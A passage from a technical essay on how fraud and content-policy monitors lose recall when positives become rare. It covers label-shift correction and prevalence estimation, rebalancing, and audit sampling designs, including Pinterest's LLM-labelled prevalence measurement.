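Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities after the fact. They used the images with known answers to fit a curve that turned each person's stated probabilities into more accurate ones:

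$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta.$$

The stated probability is p, and the corrected one is f(p). The slope α makes answers more or less extreme, and β shifts them all towards yes or no. In the 20% condition, correcting each person separately raised the miss rate to about 60% and lowered the false alarm rate to about 3%.

Epping and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since each person had judged only a modest number of images with known answers. The training prior may be another reason. Calculated from the approximate averages, d′ was about 1.5 before the correction and 1.6 after it, while c rose from about 0.4 to 1.1. At that d′, a c of about 0.9 minimizes total errors when prevalence is 20%. The correction may therefore have made people's probabilities fit the base rate better, so that a cut-off of 0.5 produced more misses, as it does in a classifier.

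A second correction of the same form worked much better when fitted to the averages of nine people's probability estimates rather than to individual estimates. It cut misses to about 9% and kept false alarms near 3%. The uncorrected averages were far too cautious. For example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Nine people together had much more evidence than their average probability reflected, and the correction adjusted for this.

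Finally, the team trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on other images against the true answers. All the networks were trained on the same pictures, 20% of them blasts, so the differences between them came from the labels. The networks' errors largely matched the labellers'. Networks trained on labels from the 20% condition missed more blasts than those trained on labels from the balanced condition, and within the 20% condition, the labels corrected at crowd level gave the lowest miss rate. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels themselves, but their stated probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels.

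This is good evidence that labellers' misses can carry over to a model trained on their labels, though it comes from a single task with two levels of feedback. Twenty per cent is also a high prevalence for a monitor. The effect could be larger at 1%, where people miss more of the events, but it could be smaller where labellers get no feedback and don't know the prevalence.

### Retraining as positives become rarer

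Many organisations retrain their monitors on recent data to keep up with new kinds of fraud or abuse. If positives have become rarer in the meantime, each new version learns a lower prior, so the monitor drifts during use in a way that a frozen classifier does not. In the example with a d′ of 2, the share of positives that a retrained monitor catches drops from 46% to 10% as prevalence falls from 10% to 1%.

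The effect may also be hard to reverse. Suppose that reviewers check only the flagged cases and the developer treats everything else as negative. If prevalence then returns to 10%, the stricter monitor will miss the positives that its predecessor would have caught. Those positives enter the next training set as negatives, so the next version's threshold stays high. Recall would stay near 10% rather than recover to 46%, unless someone also checked cases that the monitor hadn't flagged.

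This view follows from the mechanism, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the closest experiment, Albrecht and Spektor gave a recurrent network numbers between 0 and 1, with the upper half of the range forming one category. The first 500 numbers covered the whole range evenly, but 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half. The network recognised only 61% of the numbers in the category that had become rare. They interpret this bias towards the common category as the expected behaviour of a learner that minimizes errors. Networks with more hidden units or a longer memory gave similar results.

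The researchers caution that they tested only one standard type of network, and that more complex ones might behave differently under other training conditions. They also suggest that people adjust their categories through a kind of internal feedback that the network lacks. The network trained on the whole stream at once, going through it 1,000 times, so it was not retrained in successive rounds as a monitor in service is.

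The network also may not have become stricter at all. The test stream contained 161 rare items out of 999, although only about 100 of the numbers should have come from the upper half. The formula for the labels makes them partly random near the midpoint, which would explain the excess. Because the stream was drawn mostly from the lower half, many items labelled as rare would then lie just below the midpoint, and a network with its line exactly at the midpoint would recognise only about 60% of the rare category. Networks trained on a balanced stream also gave qualitatively similar results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rare category did not widen, but weak evidence that it narrowed.

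### Rebalancing the training data

The usual reply is that developers can remove the inherited prior by changing the mix of training data. They can discard negatives, repeat positives, or give more weight to errors on positives. The best-known method, SMOTE, creates artificial positives by placing each new example at a random point on the line between a real positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours.

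At a cut-off of 0.5, rebalancing does raise recall. In the table of three monitors, going from 1% to 50% positives in the training data raises it from 10% to 84%, but also raises the number of false flags from 5 to 1,571. Lowering the original monitor's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 would have had exactly the same effect without retraining.

Rebalancing makes the monitor's probabilities too high when positives are rare, which will mislead reviewers who take them literally. The rebalanced monitor gives a typical positive a probability of 88%, but if 1% of real cases are positive, the true probability for a case with that much evidence is 7%.

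*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The outcomes ranged from low blood sugar in intensive care, at 1.85% of measurements, to diabetes, in 35% of a small sample. The team trained each model on the original data and again after making the two classes equal by discarding cases, repeating cases or creating synthetic ones with SMOTE. They left the test data unchanged. No method improved how well the models ranked patients by risk. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.002 to 0.01 on average, though not always reliably.

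Calibration became clearly worse. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. If 5% of a population falls ill, giving every patient a risk of 5% yields a score of 0.048, so the increase is large for a rare outcome.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reach a similar conclusion about the wider literature. In papers that propose a new variant of SMOTE, the variant beats the original in 79% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Independent studies find that the gains shrink when the competing method is a strong classifier with a well-chosen threshold. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before setting aside the test cases. The test set can then include artificial positives close to the training cases from which SMOTE made them,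 which inflates the results. This evidence comes from tabular data, so it may not fully apply to monitors that read text.

Developers of text monitors still rebalance their training data, but they don't always keep the default cut-off. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the prompt-response pairs in the training data were harmful. The researchers resampled the data to make 20% of the pairs harmful, then chose the threshold that gave each classifier the highest F1 on separate validation data. This avoids the worst of the problem in the d′ = 2 example, which depends on leaving the cut-off at 0.5. But F1 varies with prevalence, so a threshold chosen this way may not suit data whose prevalence differs from that of the validation data.

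Rebalancing can't help with positives that labellers missed, because they are labelled as negatives and the developer doesn't know which they are. Its effect on calibration is also harder to correct for some methods than for others. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that calibration worsened steadily as oversampling increased. A formula that adjusts the probabilities for the original prevalence restored calibration in models trained after discarding negatives, but it failed for SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial examples change what positives look like as well as how common they are.

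## The view that the shift can be estimated and corrected

On this third view, a developer can measure a fall in prevalence and correct for it. The developer estimates the new base rate from the monitor's output on unlabelled cases, then substitutes it for the old one in a simple formula that corrects the probabilities without retraining. The same formula corrects the probabilities of a model when the developer has discarded negatives from its training data. The mathematics is sound, but for rare events the method needs a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate than a few thousand labelled cases can provide.

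### Replacing the old prior

Let p be the distribution of the labelled data and q that of the cases in use, with x for a case's features and y for its true label. Label shift, on which the view that only precision changes also depends, means that

$$q(x\mid y) = p(x\mid y)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } y, \qquad \text{while } q(y) \text{ may differ from } p(y).$$

Under covariate shift, by contrast, the mix of features changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that label shift suits problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, pneumonia makes people cough as it did before, but a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia. Much monitoring has this structure, although fraudsters who learn to evade the monitor would change p(x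 | y), which label shift assumes is fixed.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule in its log-odds form, where the posterior log-odds are the log likelihood ratio plus the prior log-odds. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio of every case unchanged. Subtracting the old equation from the new one therefore removes it, and only the priors remain:

$$\log\frac{q(\text{positive}\mid x)}{q(\text{negative}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(\text{positive}\mid x)}{p(\text{negative}\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

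Suppose a monitor trained at a prevalence of 10% gives a payment a 60% probability of fraud, but the prevalence has since fallen to 1%. That fall lowers the prior log-odds from −2.20 to −4.60, a drop of 2.40. A probability of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and subtracting 2.40 gives −1.99, which is a probability of 12%.

The correction also affects which cases the monitor flags. If a developer corrects a monitor trained at 10% prevalence for a prevalence of 1% but leaves the cut-off at 0.5, a payment needs an uncorrected probability of about 92% to be flagged. This lowers recall, just as retraining would, and gives the monitor a prevalence effect that it didn't have before.

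The cut-off should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the monitor should flag every case with a corrected probability above 1%. At a prevalence of 1%, it would then flag the same cases as a monitor trained on balanced data that uses a 50% cut-off.

### From the flag rate to the prevalence

All this assumes that the developer knows the new prevalence. Lipton and colleagues estimate it without new labels, by a method they call black box shift estimation. It needs only the monitor's verdicts. For a monitor that either flags a case or doesn't, it has three steps:

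1. Measure recall and the false-alarm rate on labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Run the monitor on unlabelled cases from the new period and record the share that it flags.
3. Find the prevalence that would produce this flag rate.

The flag rate is recall × π plus the false-alarm rate × (1 − π), the formula that Collot and colleagues used for judges that count violations. Solving it for π gives

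$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

With more than two categories, the error rates form a confusion matrix **C**, which gives the share of labelled cases with each combination of predicted and true label. If **f** lists how often each prediction occurs in the new data, then **C**⁻¹**f** gives the ratio of new to old prevalence for each category. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a version of this estimator in 1966 to correct the results of screening tests.

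They illustrate the problem with a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, then 5% in January. If its recall is 50% and its false-alarm rate is 0.05%, which fits the August figures, the formula gives a January prevalence of 9.9%, about twice the rate the detector reports.

The method requires that label shift hold, that every category that occurs in use also occur in the labelled data, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two categories, the last condition means that recall and the false-alarm rate must differ. If they are equal, the flag rate provides no information about prevalence. Calculating prevalence involves dividing by the difference between them, Youden's J, so a monitor that barely separates positives from negatives magnifies every error. With a J of 0.5, an error of one percentage point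 in the flag rate becomes an error of two points in the prevalence. However, the monitor doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated, so the method suits a commercial model that returns only a verdict.

A change in prevalence is easier to detect than to measure. If the three conditions hold, the flag rate of a two-category monitor changes if and only if the prevalence does. Lipton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from the training data. When half the fives were removed, comparing the classifier's outputs detected the shift more often than a leading method that compared the images.

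### Expectation-maximisation

A flag discards information, since a case with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities instead of flags. Their method uses expectation-maximisation, a technique that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the labels, and using those estimates to update the quantity of interest.

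The method uses the prevalence in the training data as its first estimate of the prevalence in the new data. It then corrects each case's probability for that estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate barely changes. Each round either raises the probability of the new data under the model or leaves it unchanged.

Take a monitor trained on data with half positives that gives only three different probabilities. It assigns 90% to 72% of positives, 50% to another 20% and 10% to the remaining 8%. For negatives the shares are the other way round. In 1,000 new cases, 100 of them positive, it will on average assign 90% to 144 cases, 50% to 200 and 10% to 656. The first round changes no probabilities, because the starting estimate is the training prevalence, and their average is 29.5%. The second round corrects each probability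 for a prior of 29.5%:

| Original probability | Cases | Corrected probability | Expected positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 144 | 79.0% | 113.8 |
| 50% | 200 | 29.5% | 59.0 |
| 10% | 656 | 4.4% | 29.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 202.0 |

The new estimate is 202 out of 1,000, or 20.2%. The third round gives 15.8%, the tenth gives 10.3%, and the estimate settles at the true value of 10%. The confusion-matrix method gives the same answer here. If the monitor flags the cases scored at 90%, its recall is 0.72, its false-alarm rate is 0.08 and its flag rate is 0.144, so π is (0.144 − 0.08) / (0.72 − 0.08), or 10%.

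Expectation-maximisation requires calibrated probabilities, and even modest errors can distort its estimate. Suppose an overconfident monitor gives probabilities of 95% and 5% where 90% and 10% would be correct. If 10% of the new cases are positive, the estimate settles at 14.4%. If none are, it settles at 5.6%, because 95% overstates the strength of the evidence and some false alarms are therefore counted as positives. When nearly every case is negative, the estimate depends almost entirely on how accurate the monitor's probabilities are for negative cases.

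Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data. They trained small neural networks on 500 cases from each of two categories, applied them to sets of 1,000 cases with prevalences from 10% to 90%, and averaged the results over ten runs. When the true prevalence was 50%, both methods estimated it to within one percentage point. When it was 10%, expectation-maximisation gave 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method gave 18.1%. The confusion-matrix estimate is probably so high because the researchers took the matrix from the training data, on which a network makes fewer errors than on new cases.

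Even these rough estimates improved accuracy. At a prevalence of 10%, the networks classified 90.1% of cases correctly before correction, 93.6% after correction by expectation-maximisation, and 94.0% when the researchers supplied the true prevalence. But accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, so it may have risen while recall fell.

Both methods fail if positives and negatives look the same. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general condition that no category's feature distribution may be a weighted combination of the others'. The paper also gives theoretical support for the robustness that others had observed in maximum-likelihood estimation, the family of methods that includes expectation-maximisation.

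### Estimating a prevalence of 0.2%

Both methods remain mathematically valid when positives become rare, but their estimates become more sensitive to small errors. If the monitor with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 flags 1.2% of 100,000 new cases, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.002 / 0.89, or about 0.22%. The monitor would produce five sixths of that flag rate even if there were no positives, so the estimate depends on the remaining sixth.

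Now suppose that the developer measured the false-alarm rate on 5,000 labelled negatives. A rate of 1% means 50 false flags. By luck alone, the number in a sample of this size varies with a standard deviation of about 7. The table gives the prevalence that the developer would infer from the same 1.2% flag rate for different counts:

| False flags among 5,000 negatives | Measured false-alarm rate | Estimated prevalence |
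|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 0.34% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 55 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 0 |
| 65 | 1.3% | −0.11% |

Ten extra false flags reduce the estimate to zero, and five more make it negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero before using them to retrain a classifier. That is sensible for retraining, but a developer who takes the zero to mean "no fraud" may be badly wrong. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, samples of these sizes give an estimate of zero or less about a quarter of the time.

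Most of the error in the estimate of π comes from the false-alarm rate. Its standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000), or 0.14 percentage points, which contributes 0.16 points to the error on π. The flag rate comes from 100,000 cases, so its standard error is only 0.034 points, which contributes about 0.04 points. Recall would contribute less than 0.01 points even if the developer had measured it on just 100 positives, with a standard error of 3 points.

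Collecting more unlabelled cases is therefore nearly useless here. Even an infinite supply would not reduce the 0.16 points, and the developer would need some 80,000 labelled negatives to bring that part of the error down to the 0.04 points that comes from the flag rate. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the developer would need about 11 million labelled negatives to get a standard error of a third of the true value. Labelling 5,000 random cases from the new period and counting the positives would give a standard error of 0.07 points in the example, less than half that of the estimate from flags.

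These calculations also help decide which cases to label. Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible. For a perfect classifier, this closeness depends on the share of the rarest category in the labelled data. They therefore recommend labelling equal numbers from every category when nothing is known about the prevalence in use. A developer who knows that positives will be rare can do better by labelling more negatives. If 5,100 labels are split equally, the false-alarm rate alone contributes an error of 0.22 points to π, compared with 0.16 points for 5,000 negatives and 100 positives.

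A stricter threshold helps more. If the monitor flagged only 1 in 10,000 negatives and still caught half the positives, false alarms would make up less than a tenth of the flags at a prevalence of 0.22%, and an error in the estimated false alarm rate would matter much less. But 5,000 labelled negatives would produce only half a false alarm on average. If the developer found none, they could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.06%, which is six times the true rate.

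Comparing two periods is easier than estimating the prevalence in either, if the monitor's error rates stay the same. A fall in prevalence from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers the flag rate from 1.178% to 1.089%. The unknown false-alarm rate nearly cancels in the difference, and with a million cases in each period the drop is about six times its standard error. With 100,000 in each, the drop is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Waiting for more cases makes the comparison more precise but less current, a trade-off that Lipton and colleagues raise for streaming data. A fall of 0.09 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would look the same as a halving of the positives.

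### Intervals instead of single figures

An estimate of 0.22% that could as easily be 0.05% or 0.45% needs an interval. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct one that remains valid in small samples and accounts for uncertainty in both the confusion matrix and the flag rates. They first put an interval around every measured quantity. They then keep every set of prevalence ratios consistent with those intervals, rather than inverting the matrix, and use linear programming to find the lowest and highest ratio for each category.

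In the rare example, 50 false flags among 5,000 negatives give a 95% interval for the false-alarm rate of about 0.74% to 1.32%. The interval for the flag rate is 1.13% to 1.27%. If recall is known, the highest prevalence that fits these intervals is 0.59%, which comes from the lowest false-alarm rate and the highest flag rate. The lowest is zero. The two intervals contain their true values together at least 90% of the time, so this range contains the true prevalence at least that often. The range is enough to rule out a prevalence of 1%, but not to show whether there are any positives.

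Li and colleagues also used estimated prevalence ratios, ignoring the uncertainty in them, to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should include the true one 90% of the time. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, the sets included the true label less than 90% of the time, even though the estimates were right on average. On benchmarks of text, images and driving scenes, Li and colleagues' intervals were shorter than those from an earlier method that carries the uncertainty through the matrix inversion.

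Bayesian quantification produces a probability distribution for the prevalence. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) treats the prevalence and all the error rates as unknown and gives each a prior distribution. The counts from the labelled cases narrow down the error rates, and the flags on the unlabelled cases narrow down the combination of error rates and prevalence. A sampling algorithm then finds the values that fit both. The prior rules out negative estimates.

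With a flat prior on the prevalence, the rare example would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.55%. The prior can also include outside knowledge, such as last year's fraud rate. When the data contain as little information as they do here, the prior will determine much of the answer, so a developer should check how much the result changes under a different prior.

Ziegler and Czyż show the benefit in a simulation with three categories, two of which the classifier could hardly tell apart. With 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled cases, the confusion-matrix method gave a negative share for one category. The Bayesian distribution was wide for each of the two similar categories but narrow for their sum, correctly showing that the data determined the sum better than either share. They also applied several methods to 150 unlabelled samples from real breast-cancer data, 30% of them malignant.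 Expectation-maximisation gave 28%, and counting the classifier's verdicts gave 34%. They argue that someone ordering drugs should rely on an interval suited to the risk that person is willing to take, rather than on either figure.

They also varied the classifier's accuracy between the labelled and unlabelled data, and found the median error still tolerable when the accuracy differed by up to 5 percentage points. This result doesn't extend to rare events, because their main category made up 70% of the cases. In the example with a prevalence of 0.22%, a change of 0.2 points in the false-alarm rate is enough to account for all the apparent positives. A Bayesian interval accounts for the uncertainty from measuring the error rates on a small sample, but not for later changes in those rates.

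### Incremental prior updates

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, try to reduce the dependence on calibration. Their method first counts the predicted labels of the cases about which the classifier is most confident, which gives an initial estimate of the prevalences. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each case's probabilities for the current estimate, and adds its most probable label to the count. Finally, it uses the resulting estimate to correct the probabilities of every case in the new data and counts the labels again.

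The researchers tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They drew 50 mixes of categories at each of several degrees of shift. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 under the most extreme shift in their main comparison, with 2,500 labelled validation images. Each figure is the mean squared error in estimating the ratio of new to old prevalence, in thousandths. Temperature scaling calibrates a classifier by dividing all its scores by one fitted number. Vector scaling fits a separate slope and offset for each category.

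| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 50.1 | – | – |
| Confusion matrix, regularised | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 14.1 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| Incremental update | 12.6 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

The choice of calibration mattered far more than the choice between the last two methods. The confusion matrix was the safest option without good calibration. Good calibration cut the error of expectation-maximisation by a factor of about 16, and the incremental update improved on that only slightly. On MNIST with temperature scaling, the new method did worse than expectation-maximisation in every setting reported.

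Since each category made up about a tenth of the original data, an error of 0.8 thousandths corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 percentage points in a category's share. That is very small for a category that makes up 10% of cases, but it is larger than the whole prevalence in the rare example.

The incremental update also handles rare events with ambiguous evidence poorly, because it counts each case as entirely one label or another. In the example with a d′ of 2 and a prevalence of 1%, only 15 cases in 10,000 have a corrected probability above 0.5. Even if the method began its final pass with the right prevalence, it would report 0.15%. Zhang and colleagues do assume an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, and the monitor in this example does not meet that assumption.

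Zhang and colleagues also found the side effect on recall. When they used the estimated prevalences to correct the classifier's outputs under the most extreme shift, accuracy rose slightly, but recall averaged over the categories fell sharply. The corrected classifier wrongly assigned fewer items to rare categories but missed more of their members. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing ways of adapting a classifier to new prevalences don't reliably improve it. Their results fit the simpler explanation that the correction worked as intended, but choosing the most probable label was the wrong rule for anyone who cares about rare categories.

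### How rare the test categories were

Some of these experiments included categories below 1%, but the scores barely reflect performance on those categories. In the artificial data of Saerens and colleagues, the lowest prevalence was 10%. In the simulations for which Ziegler and Czyż state the shares, the rarest category made up about 1.6%. Lipton and colleagues changed the category shares in MNIST and CIFAR-10 enough to make some categories very rare or absent, then scored the result over all ten. Zhang and colleagues did the same, and one of their example mixes has categories at 0.8%, 0.3% and 0.2%, but a squared error averaged over ten categories depends mostly on the common ones.

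The usual sample sizes would be too small in any case. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) compares how narrow and how reliable the intervals from different methods are, and one of its comparisons uses 1,000 validation cases, half of them positive. With 500 negatives, a false-alarm rate of 1% means five false flags. In the rare example, the standard error on π would then be half a percentage point, more than twice the estimate.

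*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) includes the test with the largest number of rare categories. It uses CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In the test, the categories' shares range from about 23% for the most common to 0.15% for the rarest, and the formula for the shares puts 83 categories below 1%. Kimura's method is a Bayesian version of black box shift estimation. It assumes that similar categories, such as cars and buses, have similar prevalences, so the estimate for a rare category can use data from similar ones. The sum of the absolute errors over all categories was 0.22, compared with 1.62 for the original method.

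Even so, a total error of 0.22 is an average of 0.22 percentage points per category, which is more than the rarest category's entire share. The comparison also gives expectation-maximisation a total error of 2.10, which is impossible because two sets of shares that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2. A monitor that sorts cases only into positives and negatives also has no similar category to borrow from.

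## The view that only sampling and audit can be trusted

The corrections for label shift all depend on error rates measured on older cases. If fraudsters invent a scheme that the monitor scores as harmless, the flag rate hardly changes, and no formula can use it to work out how many cases were missed. On the fourth view, the only way to learn what a monitor misses is to audit some of the cases it didn't flag. An audit is a careful check, usually by a person, whose result is treated as correct.

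Suppose auditors check every flag and confirm seven positives a day. The monitor could be catching 70% of ten daily positives or 7% of 100. It misses three positives a day in the first case and 93 in the second, all among the unflagged cases that nobody checks. The monitor's scores can't show which case is true, because a positive that it fails to recognise may score as low as an ordinary negative.

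### What a budget of audits buys

Audits take time, so an organisation can audit only B of the N cases that arrive each day. The obvious plan is to audit the B cases that the monitor scores highest. This requires the monitor to rank cases well, but not to produce calibrated probabilities or an estimate of the prevalence.

The chance that auditors see a given positive is then the monitor's recall at the score of the last case they can afford. The cut-off satisfies

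$$B = N\,[\,\pi\cdot\text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}\,].$$

When positives are much scarcer than audits, nearly all of the B audited cases are negatives, so the false-alarm rate stays close to B/N. The cut-off and recall therefore barely change as positives become rarer. The yield, which is the share of audits that find a positive, falls roughly in proportion to the prevalence.

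The table shows this for 100,000 cases and 500 audits a day. It assumes bell curves of equal width and a d′ of 3.1, which gives a recall of 70% when there are ten positives.

| Positives a day | Recall in the top 500 | Positives found | Yield per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 443 | 89% |
| 100 | 68% | 68 | 14% |
| 10 | 70% | 7 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.14% |

With 1,000 positives a day, there are too many for the auditors to check them all. From 100 positives a day downwards, recall hardly changes, but the yield falls about tenfold at each step. At ten positives, auditors find seven and read 493 false alarms, which is a precision of 1.4%. A manager who judges the programme by its yield may conclude that it has stopped working, even though auditors are about as likely as before to catch any given positive.

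### Auditing the unflagged cases

If 100 random audits a day are added from the other 99,500 cases, which contain the three missed positives, each day's audits have about a 0.3% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance of including even one would take about 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If the monitor missed 93 positives a day, a month would be enough. Random audits therefore take much longer to reveal a small failure than a large one.

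If auditors read a share q of unflagged cases, about 3/q missed positives must occur before there is a 95% chance that auditors have read at least one. Here q is about 0.1%, so about 3,000 must occur.

Random audits are a poor way to catch positives. Under the same assumptions, using those 100 audits on the next-highest scores would find about 0.2 extra positives a day, about 70 times as many as the random audits find. The purpose of random audits is to estimate how many positives the monitor misses.

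Usually they find nothing, and a run of clean audits still sets a limit on how many misses there can be. If a share u of the unflagged cases are positive, the chance that n random audits find none is

$$(1-u)^n \approx e^{-nu}.$$

This equals 5% when nu is about 3. After n clean audits, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the prevalence among unflagged cases is below about 3/n, a result that statisticians know as the rule of three. In the example, where auditors also confirm seven positives a day among the flagged cases, it gives the following limits:

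| Clean random audits | Time at 100 a day | Highest prevalence among unflagged cases | Most missed positives a day | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 3% | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 30 days | 0.1% | 100 | 7% |
| 36,500 | 1 year | 0.008% | 8 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 2.7 years | 0.003% | 3 | 70% |

After a clean month, the monitor could still be missing more than nine positives in ten. A clean year shows that it probably catches about half of them or more. That limit applies to the average over the year, so the monitor could still have had a bad week. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every positive they read. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises to about 4.3/n.

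### Weighting the sample by score

Score-weighted sampling is a compromise between auditing the top scores and auditing at random. Every case has some chance of an audit, but a case with a higher score has a larger chance. To estimate the number of positives, the analyst counts each one found as the inverse of its chance of selection:

$$\text{estimated positives} = \sum_{\text{positives found}} \frac{1}{p_i},$$

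where pᵢ is the chance that case i had of an audit. This cancels the deliberate bias in the sample, so the estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor. It works only if every case has a known chance above zero.

Suppose that the organisation splits its 100 daily audits of unflagged cases equally between the 4,500 with the highest scores and the remaining 95,000. With the same bell curves, the three missed positives fall into the two groups like this on average:

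| Unflagged cases | Audits | Missed positives | Chance of an audit | Each positive found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 highest-scoring | 50 | 2.3 | 1 in 90 | 90 |
| 95,000 others | 50 | 0.7 | 1 in 1,900 | 1,900 |

The time needed for a 95% chance of finding a missed positive drops from about 1,000 days to fewer than 120. But the gain comes entirely from the scores. If the monitor missed 93 positives a day, all with low scores, this design would need about two months to find one, twice as long as uniform sampling, because only half the audits go to low-scoring cases. Daily estimates also become erratic, since one positive found in the low-scoring group adds 1,900 to that day's estimate.

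### Pinterest's daily estimates

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The system estimates the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one.

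Each item's chance of selection is proportional to a weight,

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where C is the number of views that day and s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε gives even an item with a score near zero some chance. New items without a score receive a stand-in, such as the day's median, so that they stay in the pool.

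A language model then reads each sampled item and decides whether it violates the policy. The estimate combines these verdicts (Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise) with the inverse of each item's chance of selection, p:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}.$$

The risk score affects which items enter the sample but not how the language model labels them. If the scoring model deteriorates, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. When the team replaces the scoring model, it checks for bias by running the old and new scores side by side and confirming that the estimates agree within their margins of error.

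For the same number of labels, weighting by risk raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. In typical configurations, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can reliably detect a change in prevalence of 5.0% to 6.5% relative to its mean. Pinterest keeps the prevalences confidential, but if the 5.0% to 6.5% refers to comparisons between weekly averages, which the system uses for its alerts, each day's sample must contain at least about 500 violations. Ten positives a day would be too few for that precision. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that very rare violations lead to wide daily intervals, which they narrow by taking larger samples or pooling a week's data.

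A weaker signal helps less. OpenAI uses language models to search past conversations for points where a user's mood worsens, and finds that these conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Auditing only these conversations would roughly halve the number of audits needed to find each violation. However, it would not show how common violations are across all conversations, because those in which the user's mood did not worsen would never be audited.

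### When a language model is the auditor

Pinterest's system needs a language model to produce so many labels. Dobi and colleagues report that the model labels over a million items a day, about 100 times the human rate, and cuts the cost per label by about 95%. But an audit is supposed to supply the truth, and these labels come from another classifier with its own false-alarm rate.

Suppose a language model does the 100 daily audits in the split design and wrongly calls 0.5% of negatives positive. Each group of 50 audits produces one false positive every four days on average. A false positive in the high-scoring group adds 90 to the estimate, and one in the low-scoring group adds 1,900. The estimate therefore averages about 500 missed positives a day, when the true number is three. Weighting can't remove this error, because it only scales the sample up to the result the language model would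 have given by labelling every unflagged case.

Before a measurement begins, Pinterest's labelling model and its prompt must pass a test on a gold set, a collection of items labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people relabel a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the test on fresh gold sets. On these sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 within about 0.5%. This isn't very reassuring for rare violations, because a 3.2% gap in accuracy, if it consisted of false alarms, would be many times the prevalence of a rare violation.

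The paper includes an optional correction for labelling errors. It uses the same formula that estimates prevalence from a flag rate, and for rare events it also needs thousands of labelled negatives. In practice the team leaves the correction out of its main figure and monitors the error rates instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, another version of the paper, presents its analysis of labelling errors as a way to make such failures explicit.

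A person could instead check every item that the language model labels positive, which in the split design is about one item every two days. This would remove nearly all the false positives but would not recover positives that the language model missed.

Constant errors matter less for trends because they partly cancel when one week is compared with another, but errors don't always stay constant. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, daily fluctuations came less from sampling error than from ambiguous cases, the interpretation of the prompt and changes in what people were posting, none of which more labels help with. Providers also update their language models, so the team fixes the model version where it can. It also relabels older samples when a policy changes.

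### Auditors who see mostly false alarms

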